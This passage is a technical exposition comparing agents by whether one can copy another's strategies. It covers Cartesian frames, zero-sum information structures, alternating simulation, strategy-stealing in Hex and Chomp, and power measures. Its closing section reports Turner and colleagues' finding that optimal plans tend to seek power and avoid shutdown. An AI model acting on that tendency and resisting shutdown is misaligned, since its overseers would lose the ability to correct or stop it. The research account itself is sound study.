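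When the players' signals are independent given the true state, the condition splits into two comparisons. Player 1's signal in ν must be a garbling of his signal in μ, and player 2's signal in μ must be a garbling of her signal in ν. When the signals are not independent given the state, we have to compare the joint probabilities, because a signal can also be useful for what it reveals about the opponent's signal.

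But some joint information is worthless in a zero-sum game. Suppose both players see the result of the same coin toss, which is unrelated to the true state and to their other signals. They could use the coin to choose a plan together in a game where they want to coordinate, but it doesn't change the value of a zero-sum game. This follows from a more general result of Gensbittel and colleagues.

### Distances and infinite spaces

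Gensbittel and colleagues also turn Pęski's theorem into a measure of how much two information structures differ. Their *value-based distance* is the largest difference in value between the two structures in any zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1. Like deficiency, it has a second description in terms of garblings. The most that player 1 can gain by moving from μ to ν is

min over q and r of ‖μ with player 1's signal garbled by q − ν with player 2's signal garbled by r‖,

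where the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The distance is the larger of the two possible gains, from μ to ν and from ν to μ. For finite structures, the search for the best garblings is a convex optimisation problem, so we don't have to search through every game.

Suppose player 1 replaces Omar's 70% detector with Nora's 90% one, while player 2's signal stays the same. If the players' signals are independent given the true state, player 1 always gains the most in a problem where player 2 has nothing to decide. With two equally likely states, player 1 guesses the state in that problem and gets 1 if right and −1 if wrong. Player 1 averages 0.8 with Nora's detector and 0.4 with Omar's, so the better detector adds at most 0.4 in any of these games.

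Two-player structures can still behave in ways that single-agent structures cannot. If one agent keeps receiving more signals, later signals eventually add almost nothing to the value of its information in any problem with bounded payoffs. Gensbittel and colleagues construct a sequence of structures in which both players receive more and more signals, but any two structures in the sequence are at least a fixed distance apart. Their proof gives a minimum distance of only 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, though they strongly suspect that the true figure is much larger. The construction settled the last of three open problems that the game theorist Jean-François Mertens posed in 1986.

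Pęski's theorem also holds beyond finite structures. Gensbittel and colleagues prove it for signals with countably many possible values. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend it to signals and acts that can vary continuously, such as a temperature or a price, under some conditions on the payoffs and on how the players' signals depend on each other.

### Adding probability to Cartesian frames

Garrabrant and colleagues want to add probabilities partly so that the theory can describe an agent that maximises expected utility. No version with probabilities seems to have been published, but the inspectors suggest two ways to add them.

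The simplest is to put the probabilities into the outcomes. We can give each inspector a table whose rows are rules for using the signal, including randomised rules, and whose columns are the true states. Each entry records the true state and the probability of an alarm. These are the rows for following the detector:

| | faulty | sound |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | faulty, alarm 70% | sound, alarm 30% |
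| Nora | faulty, alarm 90% | sound, alarm 10% |

In a morphism from Omar's table to Nora's, the function h must leave the true state unchanged, because the entries record it. The function g must map each of Omar's rules to one of Nora's rules with the same probabilities. Such a morphism exists exactly when Nora can reproduce every pattern of alarms that Omar can produce. This is Blackwell's second claim for these two acts.

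The other way is to keep the original outcomes and attach probabilities to the environment states. We could then require that when D's states occur with their given probabilities, the states h(f) occur with the probabilities given for C. With this requirement, g(a) would have the same expected payoff as a under every utility function. This would also fix the handshake problem, because if the other side usually offers its hand, an agent could no longer pretend that it always refuses.

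With this requirement, however, Nora can't copy Omar using the table at the start of this section. If half the machines are faulty, her four environment states have probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, while Omar's have probabilities 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.35. No matching of her states to his works, because none of her probabilities add up to 0.35. She needs a random device that reverses her reading a quarter of the time, and its result has to be part of her environment state. The function h can then send each combination of true state, reading and random result to the state in which Omar's detector gives her reading after any reversal. A frame with probabilities would therefore have to specify which random devices each agent can use.

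## Copying one move at a time

A Cartesian frame compares complete plans, and even a simple agent can have a huge number of them. An agent that sees five binary signals and then makes one binary choice has more than four billion. But if we draw its situation as a tree that branches once for each signal and once for the choice, the tree has only 127 points. Comparing two agents is often easier if we work through such trees one move at a time.

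*Alternating Refinement Relations* (Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, 1998) introduced a relation for this purpose, *alternating simulation*. It extends a comparison that Robin Milner defined in 1971 for systems with only one player.

### The relation

Suppose that C's agent and D's agent play separate games. Each game has a set of positions, and each position has a label for whatever an observer can see there. At each position, the agent picks a move and its environment picks a reply, and together these determine the next position. (Papers on the subject call positions "states", but they are not the environment states of a frame, which cover the whole game.)

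An alternating simulation is a set of pairs (p, q), where p is a position in C's game and q is a position in D's game. Every pair in the set must meet two conditions:

- p and q have the same label.
- For every move by C's agent at p, D's agent has a move at q such that, for every reply by D's environment, C's environment has a reply that leads to another pair in the set.

D's agent *simulates* C's agent if some alternating simulation contains the pair of starting positions.

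Alur and colleagues also describe the relation as a contest between an antagonist, who tries to show that the copying fails, and a protagonist, who tries to keep it going. Each round has four steps:

1. The antagonist picks a move for C's agent.
2. The protagonist picks a move for D's agent.
3. The antagonist picks a reply for D's environment.
4. The protagonist picks a reply for C's environment.

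The protagonist loses if the two new positions have different labels, and wins if the contest goes on forever. D's agent simulates C's exactly when the protagonist has a winning strategy. The copier plays a real game alongside a pretend one, as with a morphism, but now it translates each move and reply as it comes.

### The umbrella in two steps

One agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella before it knows the weather, and the other sees the weather first. Each agent's game has two steps. The blind agent chooses in the first step, and the weather arrives in the second. For the other agent, the order is reversed. Suppose an observer sees nothing until the game reaches its outcome, which is ur, us, nr or ns, as before, and the game then stays at that outcome.

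The agent that sees the weather simulates the blind one. These are the related positions:

| blind agent | agent that sees the weather | how the copying continues |
|---|---|---|
| start | start | rain or sun, each leading to a related pair |
| umbrella taken | raining | take the umbrella: ur |
| umbrella taken | sunny | take the umbrella: us |
| umbrella left at home | raining | leave it: nr |
| umbrella left at home | sunny | leave it: ns |
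| any final outcome | the same outcome | nothing changes |

For example, suppose the blind agent takes the umbrella. The other agent has nothing to decide yet, and its environment makes it rain. The other agent then takes its umbrella too, so the outcome is ur. In the pretend game, the blind agent's environment can now make it rain, which also gives ur.

The blind agent cannot copy the agent that sees the weather. Suppose it tries by taking the umbrella. In the pretend game, the protagonist must choose the weather that the other agent sees. If it chooses rain, the antagonist can have that agent take its umbrella, which makes ur certain in the pretend game. But the blind agent's weather is still undecided, and the antagonist can make it sunny, which gives the outcome us. The other three combinations of umbrella and weather fail in the same way.

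The result depends on what an observer can see halfway through. If the label recorded whether the agent was already carrying an umbrella, the agent that sees the weather could no longer simulate the blind one, because it would have to match a choice it had not yet made.

### How the relation differs from a morphism

In a one-step game, alternating simulation amounts to comparing ensurable sets, because each option can have its own function for translating replies. So the agent that always gets x simulates the player of matching pennies, although there is no morphism between them.

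In *Observational Preorders for Alternating Transition Systems*, Demangeon, Dima and Varacca (2023) write alternating simulation, for longer games, as a pair of functions. The first translates the agent's moves forwards, and the second translates the environment's replies backwards. The second function takes the move being copied as one of its inputs.

This extra freedom breaks the symmetry between agent and environment that morphisms have. Alur and colleagues point out that one agent can simulate a second even if the second's environment doesn't simulate the first's. In matching pennies, the opponent has a reply to either side of the coin that gives x, but cannot guarantee x by moving first.

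Results about individuals also do not carry over to teams. Suppose Alice and Bob can shake hands in one world but not in another. Alice in the second world simulates Alice in the first, because Bob might refuse in the first world. The same is true of Bob. As a team, however, they can guarantee a handshake in the first world but not in the second.

In games with several steps, alternating simulation can also be stricter than a morphism. Suppose two people each watch a coin toss and have no choices to make. The first coin lands on Monday under a cover, which comes off on Tuesday. The second coin lands in full view on Tuesday. The two watchers have the same frame, with one row and the outcomes heads and tails. But the second watcher doesn't simulate the first, because after Monday the first watcher's outcome is settled, while the second watcher's environment can still produce either outcome.

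### Goals over time

*Alternating-time temporal logic*, or ATL, is a language for stating what an agent or a team can enforce over time, whatever everyone else does. For example, it can express that an agent can eventually reach a target, or that it can stay out of danger forever. A more general version, ATL*, allows goals with more complicated timing. Alur and colleagues give the example that an agent can ensure that either only finitely many requests are sent or infinitely many grants are given.

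If D's agent simulates C's, every such claim that is true of C's agent is also true of D's. This includes nested claims, such as "the agent can reach a position from which it can make its umbrella match the weather". The claims may combine abilities with "and" and "or", but they may not deny that the agent has an ability or describe what other players can enforce.

Alur and colleagues also prove the converse. If D's agent doesn't simulate C's in a finite game, the antagonist can win within some fixed number of rounds. We can turn its winning strategy into a nested claim that is true of C's agent and false of D's. For the two coins, the claim is that after one step the watcher will be certain of heads or certain of tails.

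Demangeon and colleagues state the same preservation result in terms of strategies. The forward function turns any strategy for C's agent into one for D's agent, and the backward function turns any strategy for D's environment into one for C's. They prove that one agent simulates another exactly when such a translation always leads to matching histories. The translation may use the whole history, but the current pair of positions and the latest moves are always enough.

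### How hard it is to check

We can check for alternating simulation by elimination. We start with every pair of positions that have the same label and delete any pair that fails the second condition. A deletion may make other pairs fail, so we repeat the check until every remaining pair passes.

In the umbrella example, 13 pairs of positions have matching labels. When we check whether the agent that sees the weather simulates the blind one, the first pass deletes four pairs whose positions are at different stages of the game, leaving the nine pairs in the table. In the other direction, the first pass also deletes all the pairs in which both games are halfway through, and the second pass deletes the pair of starting positions.

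Alur and colleagues show that elimination takes polynomial time and that the problem is PTIME-complete, or among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Finding a morphism between two tables is NP-complete, but elimination avoids that difficulty because each move can have its own backward translation, so we can check moves separately. *Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations* (2012) speeds up the check by turning it into a simpler game on a graph.

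*Alternating trace containment* instead compares whole strategies by their possible histories. For every strategy of C's agent, D's agent must have a strategy such that every history of labels possible under D's strategy is also possible under C's. This amounts to comparing ensurable sets when the outcomes are histories. Alternating simulation implies alternating trace containment, but the coin example shows that the converse is false, since both watchers see the same possible histories.

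Trace containment is a weaker requirement than alternating simulation, but it is much harder to check. Alur and colleagues prove that checking it is EXPTIME-complete, so any method that always works must take more than polynomial time on some games. Trace containment can hold even when alternating simulation fails, but an engineer who finds a simulation doesn't need to check trace containment separately, because the simulation guarantees it.

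### Replacing a component

Alur and colleagues developed the relation to check whether a new component can replace another in a larger system. An engineer may want to know, for example, whether a design for a ticket machine meets its specification. An ordinary test checks whether the specification allows everything the design might do. A machine with a blocked coin slot could pass, because it never takes a coin without giving a ticket.

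Alternating simulation treats the customer as a separate player and compares what the machine can enforce against that player. If the design simulates the specification, it can enforce every goal that the machine can enforce in the specification, so the engineer doesn't have to prove each goal again. But the model of the new system has to include everything customers might do, because a missing reply counts as an advantage for the machine under this relation, just as a promise from the environment counts as a gain in strength under a morphism.

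Control engineers use the same idea to move a controller from a simplified model to a real machine. The model divides the machine's possible conditions into a finite number of cells, and the engineer designs a controller for those cells. If the real machine's controller simulates the model's controller, it can follow any plan made in the model.

The copying agent may need a memory. In the umbrella example, an agent that sees rain has to remember whether it is copying an agent that took its umbrella. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (Calbert, Girard and Jungers, 2024) studies how much a controller has to store. In its example, a system must get from the first of five cells to the last, and the second and third cells overlap. The best plan takes three steps and begins by moving from the first cell to the third. If the system lands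 in the overlap, the controller must remember that the plan placed it in the third cell.

A stricter relation requires the model to allow for every cell in which the system might appear to be. The controller can then choose its next move from the current cell alone, without this memory, but the best plan takes four steps in the worst case. If no cells overlap, the two relations are the same. Calbert and colleagues prove that the order of "every" and "some" in each relation determines what information its controller needs when it acts.

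### Random moves and approximate copying

The obvious way to extend alternating simulation to players who can randomise is to require D's agent to reproduce the probabilities of C's next positions. *Game Refinement Relations and Metrics* (de Alfaro, Majumdar and colleagues, 2008) shows that this requirement is too strict if we care only about what each agent can achieve.

For example, suppose a lamp turns either red or blue. C's agent has one move, and its environment can set the chance of red anywhere from 30% to 70%. D's agent has two moves. The first lets its environment set the chance of red from 0% to 60%, and the second from 40% to 100%. D's agent can guarantee at least a 40% chance of whichever colour it wants by choosing the right move, while C's agent can guarantee only 30%. But however D's agent mixes its moves, its environment can vary the chance of red by 60 percentage points.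 That range can't fit inside C's, which spans only 40 points, so D's agent can't reproduce C's probabilities.

De Alfaro and colleagues instead fix the goal before the agents choose their moves. They define a distance d(p, q) that measures how far an agent at q can fall short of one at p. It is the smallest distance that satisfies

d(p, q) = max{difference in labels, maxₖ [vₖ(p) − vₖ(q)]}.

Here k gives each position a value between 0 and 1, and vₖ(p) is the highest average value that the agent at p can guarantee after one step. One position's value can exceed another's by at most the distance from the first to the second. In the lamp example, the distance from C's starting position to D's is 0, and the distance from D's to C's is 0.1.

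The distance equals the largest shortfall for any goal that can be written in a logic called the quantitative μ-calculus, such as maximising the chance of reaching a target or of staying safe forever. The distance also restores the symmetry between agent and environment, because with randomised moves, each side can prevent whatever the other cannot guarantee.

These gains require a lot of computation. *Algorithms for Game Metrics* (2008) gives a method for deciding whether a distance is below a chosen threshold, but for a game of size n, its time bound is n raised to a power that grows like n⁵. Even the bound for checking whether the distance is exactly 0 has an exponent that grows like n³.

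## Strategy-stealing arguments in two-player games

Garrabrant says that a morphism lets one agent "strategy-steal" from another. The term comes from a family of proofs about board games, each showing that one player does at least as well as the other because she could use the other's strategy. The best known is about Hex, which Piet Hein invented in 1942 and John Nash rediscovered in 1948.

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons with N cells on each side. White tries to connect the top and bottom with a chain of white stones, and Black tries to connect the left and right sides with a chain of black ones. Stones never move or leave the board.

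### Nash's argument for Hex

Nash observed that the first player can always win, whatever the size of the board. Lagarias and Sleator, in *Who Wins Misère Hex?*, set out the proof:

1. Hex cannot end in a draw, because a full board always contains a winning chain for one of the players. The game is also finite, so one of the players must have a winning strategy.
2. Suppose that the second player has it.
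3. The first player can then place a stone anywhere, ignore it and pretend to be the second player. She follows the winning strategy, reflected so that it connects her own two sides.
4. If the strategy tells her to play where the ignored stone is, she plays in any other empty cell and ignores that stone instead.
5. The ignored stone is her own, so it can only help her, and she wins. But the players can't both win, so the second player has no winning strategy. The first player must therefore have one.

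If draws were possible, the last step would show only that the second player can't force a win. Bonnet, Jamain and Saffidine point out in *Draws, Zugzwangs, and PSPACE-Completeness in the Slither Connection Game* that the argument proves no more than this for Twixt and Havannah, two other connection games. The same is true of noughts and crosses, which ends in a draw if both sides play well.

The reflection in step 3 requires the players to have symmetric roles. The roles are not symmetric on a board with four rows and five columns, because one player has a shorter distance to cover. Henderson and Hayward describe how that player can win even when moving second, using Claude Shannon's strategy of matching cells in pairs. Whenever the opponent plays in one cell of a pair, the player takes the other.

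Ignoring a stone in steps 3 to 5 is safe only if an extra move never hurts. This is true in Hex but not in every game.

### When moving is a burden

Suppose two coins lie on a table. Two players take turns removing one coin, and a player who can't move loses. The roles are symmetric and there are no draws, but the second player wins by taking the last coin.

If the first player tries to steal this strategy, she takes a coin, ignores that it is gone, and waits for her opponent to take one. The strategy then requires her to take the remaining coin, but she has already taken it, and there is no other coin to take instead.

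In misère Hex, the player who completes a chain loses. Lagarias and Sleator prove that on an N×N board, the first player can win when N is even and the second player can win when N is odd.

Their proof also uses strategy stealing. The player who lacks a winning strategy tries to steal the opponent's, again ignoring one of her own stones. This extra stone can't break a chain that the opponent has already completed, so the stolen strategy fails only if she runs out of other cells to play in. If the opponent's strategy always won with at least one cell empty, she could steal it, which is impossible. The losing player can therefore prolong the game until the board is full. The last stone completes the losing chain, and the first player has to place it when the number of cells is odd.

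Slither is a connection game in which players may also move their stones and the rules forbid some arrangements. Bonnet and colleagues found a position in which White is to move and loses, but would win without one particular white stone. Nash's argument therefore doesn't apply to Slither, although in practice moving first is a great advantage.

### The argument for Chomp

Chomp needs a different argument, because a bad first move can lose the game. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, describe it as a contest over a chocolate bar with poison in the top right square. Players take turns choosing a square and eating it, along with everything that remains below it, to its left, or both. Whoever eats the poison loses. A 2×2 bar looks like this:

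| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| top | a | poison |
| bottom | c | b |

Choosing c removes only c, and choosing any other square also removes c. Suppose the first player opens with c. Either this wins, or the second player has a winning reply. Any reply leaves the bar as it would have been if the first player had opened with that square, so the first player could have won by opening with the winning reply instead. She therefore has a winning move in either case.

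On the 2×2 bar, the first player wins by taking c. The second player then takes a or b, the first player takes the other, and the second player has to eat the poison.

On a 3×3 bar, opening with the bottom left corner loses. The second player replies with the centre square, which leaves two squares to the left of the poison and two below it. He then matches each of the first player's moves on the other side until only the poison is left for her. She could have won by opening with the centre square herself.

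The same argument covers both bars, but it doesn't determine which opening wins.

### Stealing as a form of copying

We can also describe Nash's argument with Cartesian frames. In the first player's table, the options are her complete plans for the game and the environment states are the second player's complete plans. Each entry is one of two outcomes, "player 1 wins" or "player 2 wins". The second player's table has the same entries with rows and columns swapped.

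We need a *relabelling*, a one-to-one renaming of outcomes, because the two players want opposite outcomes. An ordinary morphism from the second player's table to the first player's would mean that if he could guarantee "player 2 wins", she could too, which would not help her. Swapping the two outcomes in his table turns a win for him into a win for her, so we can call the outcomes in both tables "win" and "loss".

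The two players in Hex have different goals, but the swap works because connecting top to bottom is exactly as hard as connecting left to right. Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption about AI systems, which is named after these arguments, also involves agents with different goals.

Even with the relabelling, requiring a morphism is too strict. On a board with a single cell, the first player wins with her only move, and the second player never gets to play. His table contains one loss and hers contains one win. She does better than he does, but there is no morphism between the tables because the entries are different.

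A weaker definition requires only that the copy turn out at least as well. Let ≤ be an order on the outcomes. An *order-based morphism* from a frame C to a frame D has the same two functions, g and h, as an ordinary morphism, but the two outcomes need not be equal. For every option a of C and every state f of D, it requires only that

a·h(f) ≤ g(a)⋆f.

In Hex, a loss ranks below a win. Nash's strategy-stealing argument then gives an order-based morphism from the second player's relabelled table to the first player's. To define it, we list the cells in a fixed order, and whenever the first player needs a cell for an ignored stone, she uses the first empty one on the list.

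- The function g turns a plan for the second player into a plan for the first. She places a stone to ignore and then follows the reflected plan, as in the proof.
- The function h turns her real opponent's plan into a plan for the opponent in the pretend game. At each turn, the pretend opponent works out what the real board looks like and makes the real opponent's next move, reflected. If the real board is already full, he plays in the only cell left in the pretend game.

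The position of the ignored stone depends only on the moves so far, so h doesn't depend on which plan she is copying, as the definition requires. Continuing both games until the board is full never changes the winner. Apart from the reflection, the final boards then differ in at most one cell, and the first player has her own stone there in the real game. So she does at least as well in the real game as in the pretend one.

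Order-based morphisms preserve guarantees of the form "at least w", because g(a)⋆f is never worse than a·h(f). A winning strategy for the second player would therefore give the first player one too. These morphisms don't always preserve other guarantees. On a one-cell board, for example, the second player can guarantee a loss, but the first player can't. An order-based comparison therefore assumes how the agents rank the outcomes, but not how much each outcome is worth to them.

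Ordinary morphisms are the special case in which no two different outcomes are comparable, so "at most" means "equal". Shulman (2018), in *The 2-Chu-Dialectica construction and the polycategory of multivariable adjunctions*, uses this fact to unify the Chu construction, which requires equality, with Valeria de Paiva's Dialectica construction, which requires only an inequality.

### Questions and answers

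Peter Vojtáš used the same kind of map to compare infinite quantities in set theory. In *Questions and answers*, Blass explains this map in terms of problems. A problem consists of some questions, some possible answers, and a relation that determines which answers are correct for each question. In the language of frames, answers are options, questions are environment states, and the outcomes are "incorrect" and "correct", in that order.

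A morphism from problem A to problem B translates B's questions into A's questions and A's answers into B's answers. If an answer is correct for the translated question, its translation must be correct for the original question.

For example, suppose that the correct answer in A is the exact time of a train, and a correct answer in B is any time within five minutes of it. The maps that leave every question and answer unchanged form a morphism from A to B, because an exact time is also within five minutes. An ordinary morphism would also have to keep wrong answers wrong. These maps don't, because a time three minutes off is wrong in A but right in B.

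Computer scientists use similar translations to reduce one search problem to another. Blass thinks it more natural for the step that translates the answer back to use the original question as well. An agent in a frame would then see the environment state before choosing an option, which the definition doesn't allow.

Blass also defines the *negation* of a problem, which swaps questions with answers and correct with incorrect, so the questioner succeeds exactly when the answerer fails. Negating the first player's table in Hex gives the second player's relabelled table. Nash's argument is therefore an order-based morphism from the negation of that table to the table itself.

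### Conway's comparison of games

Nash's argument compares the two players of one game. In the 1970s, John Conway developed a theory that can compare two games from one player's point of view. The players, Left and Right, take turns, and a player who can't move loses. Schleicher and Stoll, in *An Introduction to Conway's Games and Numbers*, define two operations:

- The *sum* G + H places two games side by side. At each turn, a player picks one of them and moves in it.
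- The *negative* −G is G with the two players' moves swapped.

G − H means G + (−H). In this combined game, Left plays as herself in G and takes Right's role in H. Conway defines G ≥ H to mean that Left can win G − H when Right moves first. Larsson, Nowakowski and Santos (2016) explain in *When game comparison becomes play* that this is equivalent to Left doing at least as well in G + X as in H + X for every game X.

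For example, the game 1 has a single move that only Left can make, and the game * has a single move that either player can make. Swapping the players leaves * unchanged, so 1 − * consists of one move for Left and one shared move. Right starts and has to make the shared move. Left then makes her own move, and Right can't move, so 1 ≥ *.

But * and 0 are incomparable. Subtracting either from the other leaves one coin, which Right takes, and Left then has no move.

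A mirror strategy for Left in G − G proves that G ≥ G. Whenever Right moves in one copy, Left makes the same move in the other, where the roles are swapped. She always has a reply, so Right eventually runs out of moves. The game with two coins is * − *, and the second player wins it this way.

### How Joyal's strategies compose

In *A categorification of Conway's theory of games*, Joyal defines a map from H to G as a strategy that wins G − H for Left when Right moves first. *Games and Full Completeness for Multiplicative Linear Logic* (2013) credits Joyal's 1977 work as the first, to its authors' knowledge, to make games and winning strategies into a category, a system of objects and composable maps.

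Suppose that Left has winning strategies for G − J and J − H and wants one for G − H. She plays the real game while imagining the two games that involve J:

1. If Right moves in G, she looks up her reply in G − J.
2. If that reply is in G, she plays it in the real game.
3. If it is in −J, she treats it as a move by Right in the J of the other imagined game and looks up her reply in J − H.
4. If the new reply is in −H, she plays it in the real game. If it is in J, she treats it as a move by Right in −J, looks up her reply in G − J, and continues from step 2.

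If Right moves in −H instead, Left starts with J − H. Because J is finite, she can't keep switching between the imagined games forever, and she eventually reaches a move she can play in the real game. Larsson and colleagues call this the swivel-chair strategy. They also show that combining three strategies gives the same result whichever two Left combines first. The mirror strategy is the map that leaves a game unchanged.

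In both Joyal's category and Cartesian frames, maps compose through a middle object that nobody plays. But Joyal's maps translate one move at a time, so they resemble alternating simulation more than morphisms between tables of complete plans.

### Knowing that a winning move exists without finding it

Nash proved that the first player has a winning move in Hex, but his proof does not identify the move. Henderson and Hayward report that computer search can find every winning first move on boards up to 8×8, but search becomes impractical as boards grow.

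Bodwin and Grossman find that, in games where a stealing argument guarantees a winning move, finding that move can be as hard as solving any game at all. For example, suppose the first player in chess could choose which side to play. She could avoid losing, because either White can force at least a draw or Black can force a win. But nobody has proved which side she should choose.

Bodwin and Grossman show that the difficulty remains in games much more like Hex and Chomp, proving that finding a winning move is *PSPACE-hard* in both cases. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It contains all of NP, and a fast method for a PSPACE-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

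In games like Chomp, players take turns picking items from a collection in which some items lie below others. Picking an item removes it and everything below it, and a player with nothing left to pick loses. Daniel Grier proved that determining who wins such a game is PSPACE-complete.

Take any game P of this kind and add a new item m below all the others. The first player can win this larger game, by the argument for Chomp. If she picks m, the second player has to start P, so picking m wins exactly when the player who starts P loses. In that case it is her only winning move, because any other pick also removes m, which makes it the same as an opening move in P. Anyone who could find a winning move in the larger game could therefore work out who wins P.

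For games like Hex, the proof starts from a partly filled board with Red to move. Stefan Reisch had shown that determining the winner of such a position is PSPACE-complete. Bodwin and Grossman build a symmetric game from two copies of the board and two tokens, one red and one blue. A player wins by holding one of the following:

- both tokens
- the red token and a winning chain for Red on at least one board
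- the blue token and winning chains for Blue on both boards

After one player takes a token, the other must take the remaining one. The first player wins by opening with the blue token exactly when Blue can win the original position. If Blue can win it, the first player places a stone anywhere and then answers each of her opponent's moves on the board where it was made. If Red can win it, her opponent moves first on the board she didn't play on and wins there as Red. With only one board, the result could depend on who moved next after the players took the tokens.

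These results don't show that Hex or Chomp is hard from the usual starting position. Each board size has only one starting position, and the standard ways of proving hardness don't work for such a sparse set of problems.

### Two meanings of "can copy"

The claim that an agent can copy a strategy may mean that a suitable strategy exists among its options, or that the agent can find one and carry it out. Comparisons between frames use only the first meaning, because a frame's options include every complete plan, however hard it is to compute.

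In Hex, a program that plays second can easily be adapted to play first by reflecting the board and keeping track of one ignored stone. Bodwin and Grossman note that, in draw-free games of this kind, even players with limited computing power should prefer to move first. But adapting the program doesn't give the first player a winning strategy, since the second player has none to copy. In Chomp, the first player also has to know whether opening with the corner wins, which may be as hard as solving the game.

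Bodwin and Grossman also describe a game in which limited computing power probably changes who wins. It works like a game in which player 1 designs a lock and player 2 wins by producing a key that opens it. If he fails, player 1 must produce one or lose. With unlimited computing power, player 2 always wins, because he can find a key if there is one, and otherwise player 1 can't open the lock either.

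In practice, player 1 can choose a secret key and build the lock around it with a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Player 2 then can't find a key in a reasonable time, so player 1 wins by revealing hers. A table of every possible plan includes a winning row for player 2, but if one-way functions exist, as cryptographers assume, no winning row remains when the table is limited to plans he could carry out in a reasonable time.

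## Measuring power by the options an agent can copy

Comparing agents by whether one can copy the other's strategies leaves many pairs unranked, such as the student who could still cheat and the student who knows that her teacher is demanding. A numerical measure of power ranks every pair, so it needs some convention for ranking these. When one agent can copy the other, we can test the measure by checking whether it ever ranks the copied agent above the copier.

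### Counting and averaging

The driver with two roads and the driver who has only the highway can copy each other, so a measure that passes this test must give them the same score.

| measure | two roads | highway only |
|---|---|---|
| different options | 2 | 1 |
| outcomes that occur in the table | 3 | 1 |
| best outcome that might occur | 7 | 5 |
| ensurable sets | 4 | 4 |

The first three measures fail. Counting options fails even after we delete all duplicates.

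Counting ensurable sets passes for any two tables, because a copier can ensure whatever the copied agent can. Averaging the guaranteed payoff over many utility functions also passes, because the copier's guaranteed payoff is at least as high for each function.

The count is a special case of the average. Suppose we toss a fair coin for each outcome to decide whether it is worth 1 or 0. The agent's guaranteed payoff is 1 if it can ensure the set of outcomes worth 1, and 0 otherwise. Its average guaranteed payoff is therefore the share of all sets of outcomes that it can ensure.

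These are the three students' scores. In the last column, each grade's value is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1.

| | ensurable sets, out of 32 | average guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| student today | 18 | 0.55 |
| informed student | 20 | 0.58 |
| student yesterday | 25 | 0.68 |

Yesterday's student scores higher than the informed one on both measures, but this depends on which utility functions we average over. If we include only those that make an A+ worthless, the option to cheat adds nothing, and yesterday's student scores 0.55, below the informed student's 0.58. Today's student can't score higher than either of the others under any choice of utility functions, because they can both copy her.

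### POWER as average optimal value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) also averages over goals, but it uses the best payoff an agent can expect instead of the best it can guarantee. The agent moves through a finite set of positions, and its choice at each one determines how likely it is to move to each of the others or stay put. This is a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards.

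A reward function R gives each position a number. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. Let V_R(s, γ) be the highest total reward the agent can expect if it starts at position s. Turner and colleagues define

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over some chosen distribution of reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

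In a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, for example, the player can go left and die, or go right to a junction that leads to a cherry or an apple. The game stays in whichever end state the player reaches. Suppose the rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

At the dead end, the player gets whatever reward that position happens to have, so its POWER is 1/2. At the junction, the player can pick the better of two rewards. The chance that both are at most t is t², so the average of the better one is

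∫₀¹ (1 − t²) dt = 2/3.

If only the end position matters, going right is the best first move with probability 2/3, because each of the three ends is equally likely to have the highest reward.

POWER passes the test if copying has to preserve probabilities. When one position offers every pattern of later visits that another does, with the same probabilities, its best plan is at least as good under every reward function. But POWER can fail the test for ordinary morphisms. In the handshake example, suppose that the other side offers its hand nine times out of ten, and that the values of a handshake and of no handshake are independent and uniform. The agent that can shake hands prefers to do so half the time, by 1/3 on average, so its POWER is

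1/2 + 0.9 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.65.

The agent with no choice can copy the other agent by pretending that the environment always refuses, but has a POWER of only 1/2. Any measure that counts the environment's likely help can fail in this way, because morphisms don't account for that help.

### The theorem about relabellings

POWER also depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the only reward function in the distribution rewards death and nothing else, the dead end has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore take an arbitrary reward function and consider all its relabellings, the ways of reassigning its rewards to positions.

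If death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, there are six:

| death | cherry | apple | best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

The theorem covers choices such as going left or right. Suppose that swapping some pairs of positions turns everything the agent could do after going left into something it could do after going right. Suppose also that the agent can only go left or right, and that it can reach the positions involved only through these two moves. Then, for any reward function, going right is optimal for at least half of its relabellings.

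The proof applies the same swap to the rewards. If going left is better under some reward function, then after the swap the copy on the right is worth what the left was worth, and the left is worth only what the copy was worth before, so going right is better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so the relabellings that make going left better can't outnumber those that make going right better. Ties count for both sides, which is why the result is "at least half".

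This guarantee is weaker than the one from copying without relabelling. If the junction led to the same death as well as to the fruit, an agent there could copy an agent at the dead end and do at least as well under every reward function. The junction offers only a relabelled copy, so the guarantee covers only half the relabellings of each function.

The result also depends on how finely we describe the positions. Suppose the player can choose between three ghosts on the left, and the final screen shows which one killed the player. There are then three ways to die and two kinds of fruit, so going left is best with probability 3/5 if the rewards are independent. Merging outcomes never destroys a morphism, but merging the three deaths here reverses which move is usually better.

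Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Such an agent may pass through a given position, but it will usually not stay there permanently if it could stay somewhere else. A robot that has been shut down cannot go anywhere else, so for most relabellings the best plan avoids shutdown.

A move to a position with more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one example, a move to a position with a POWER of 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3, while a move to a position with a POWER of 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3. The position with more POWER gives access to an extra end position, but for most reward functions it is a detour.

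### Agents that do not choose optimally

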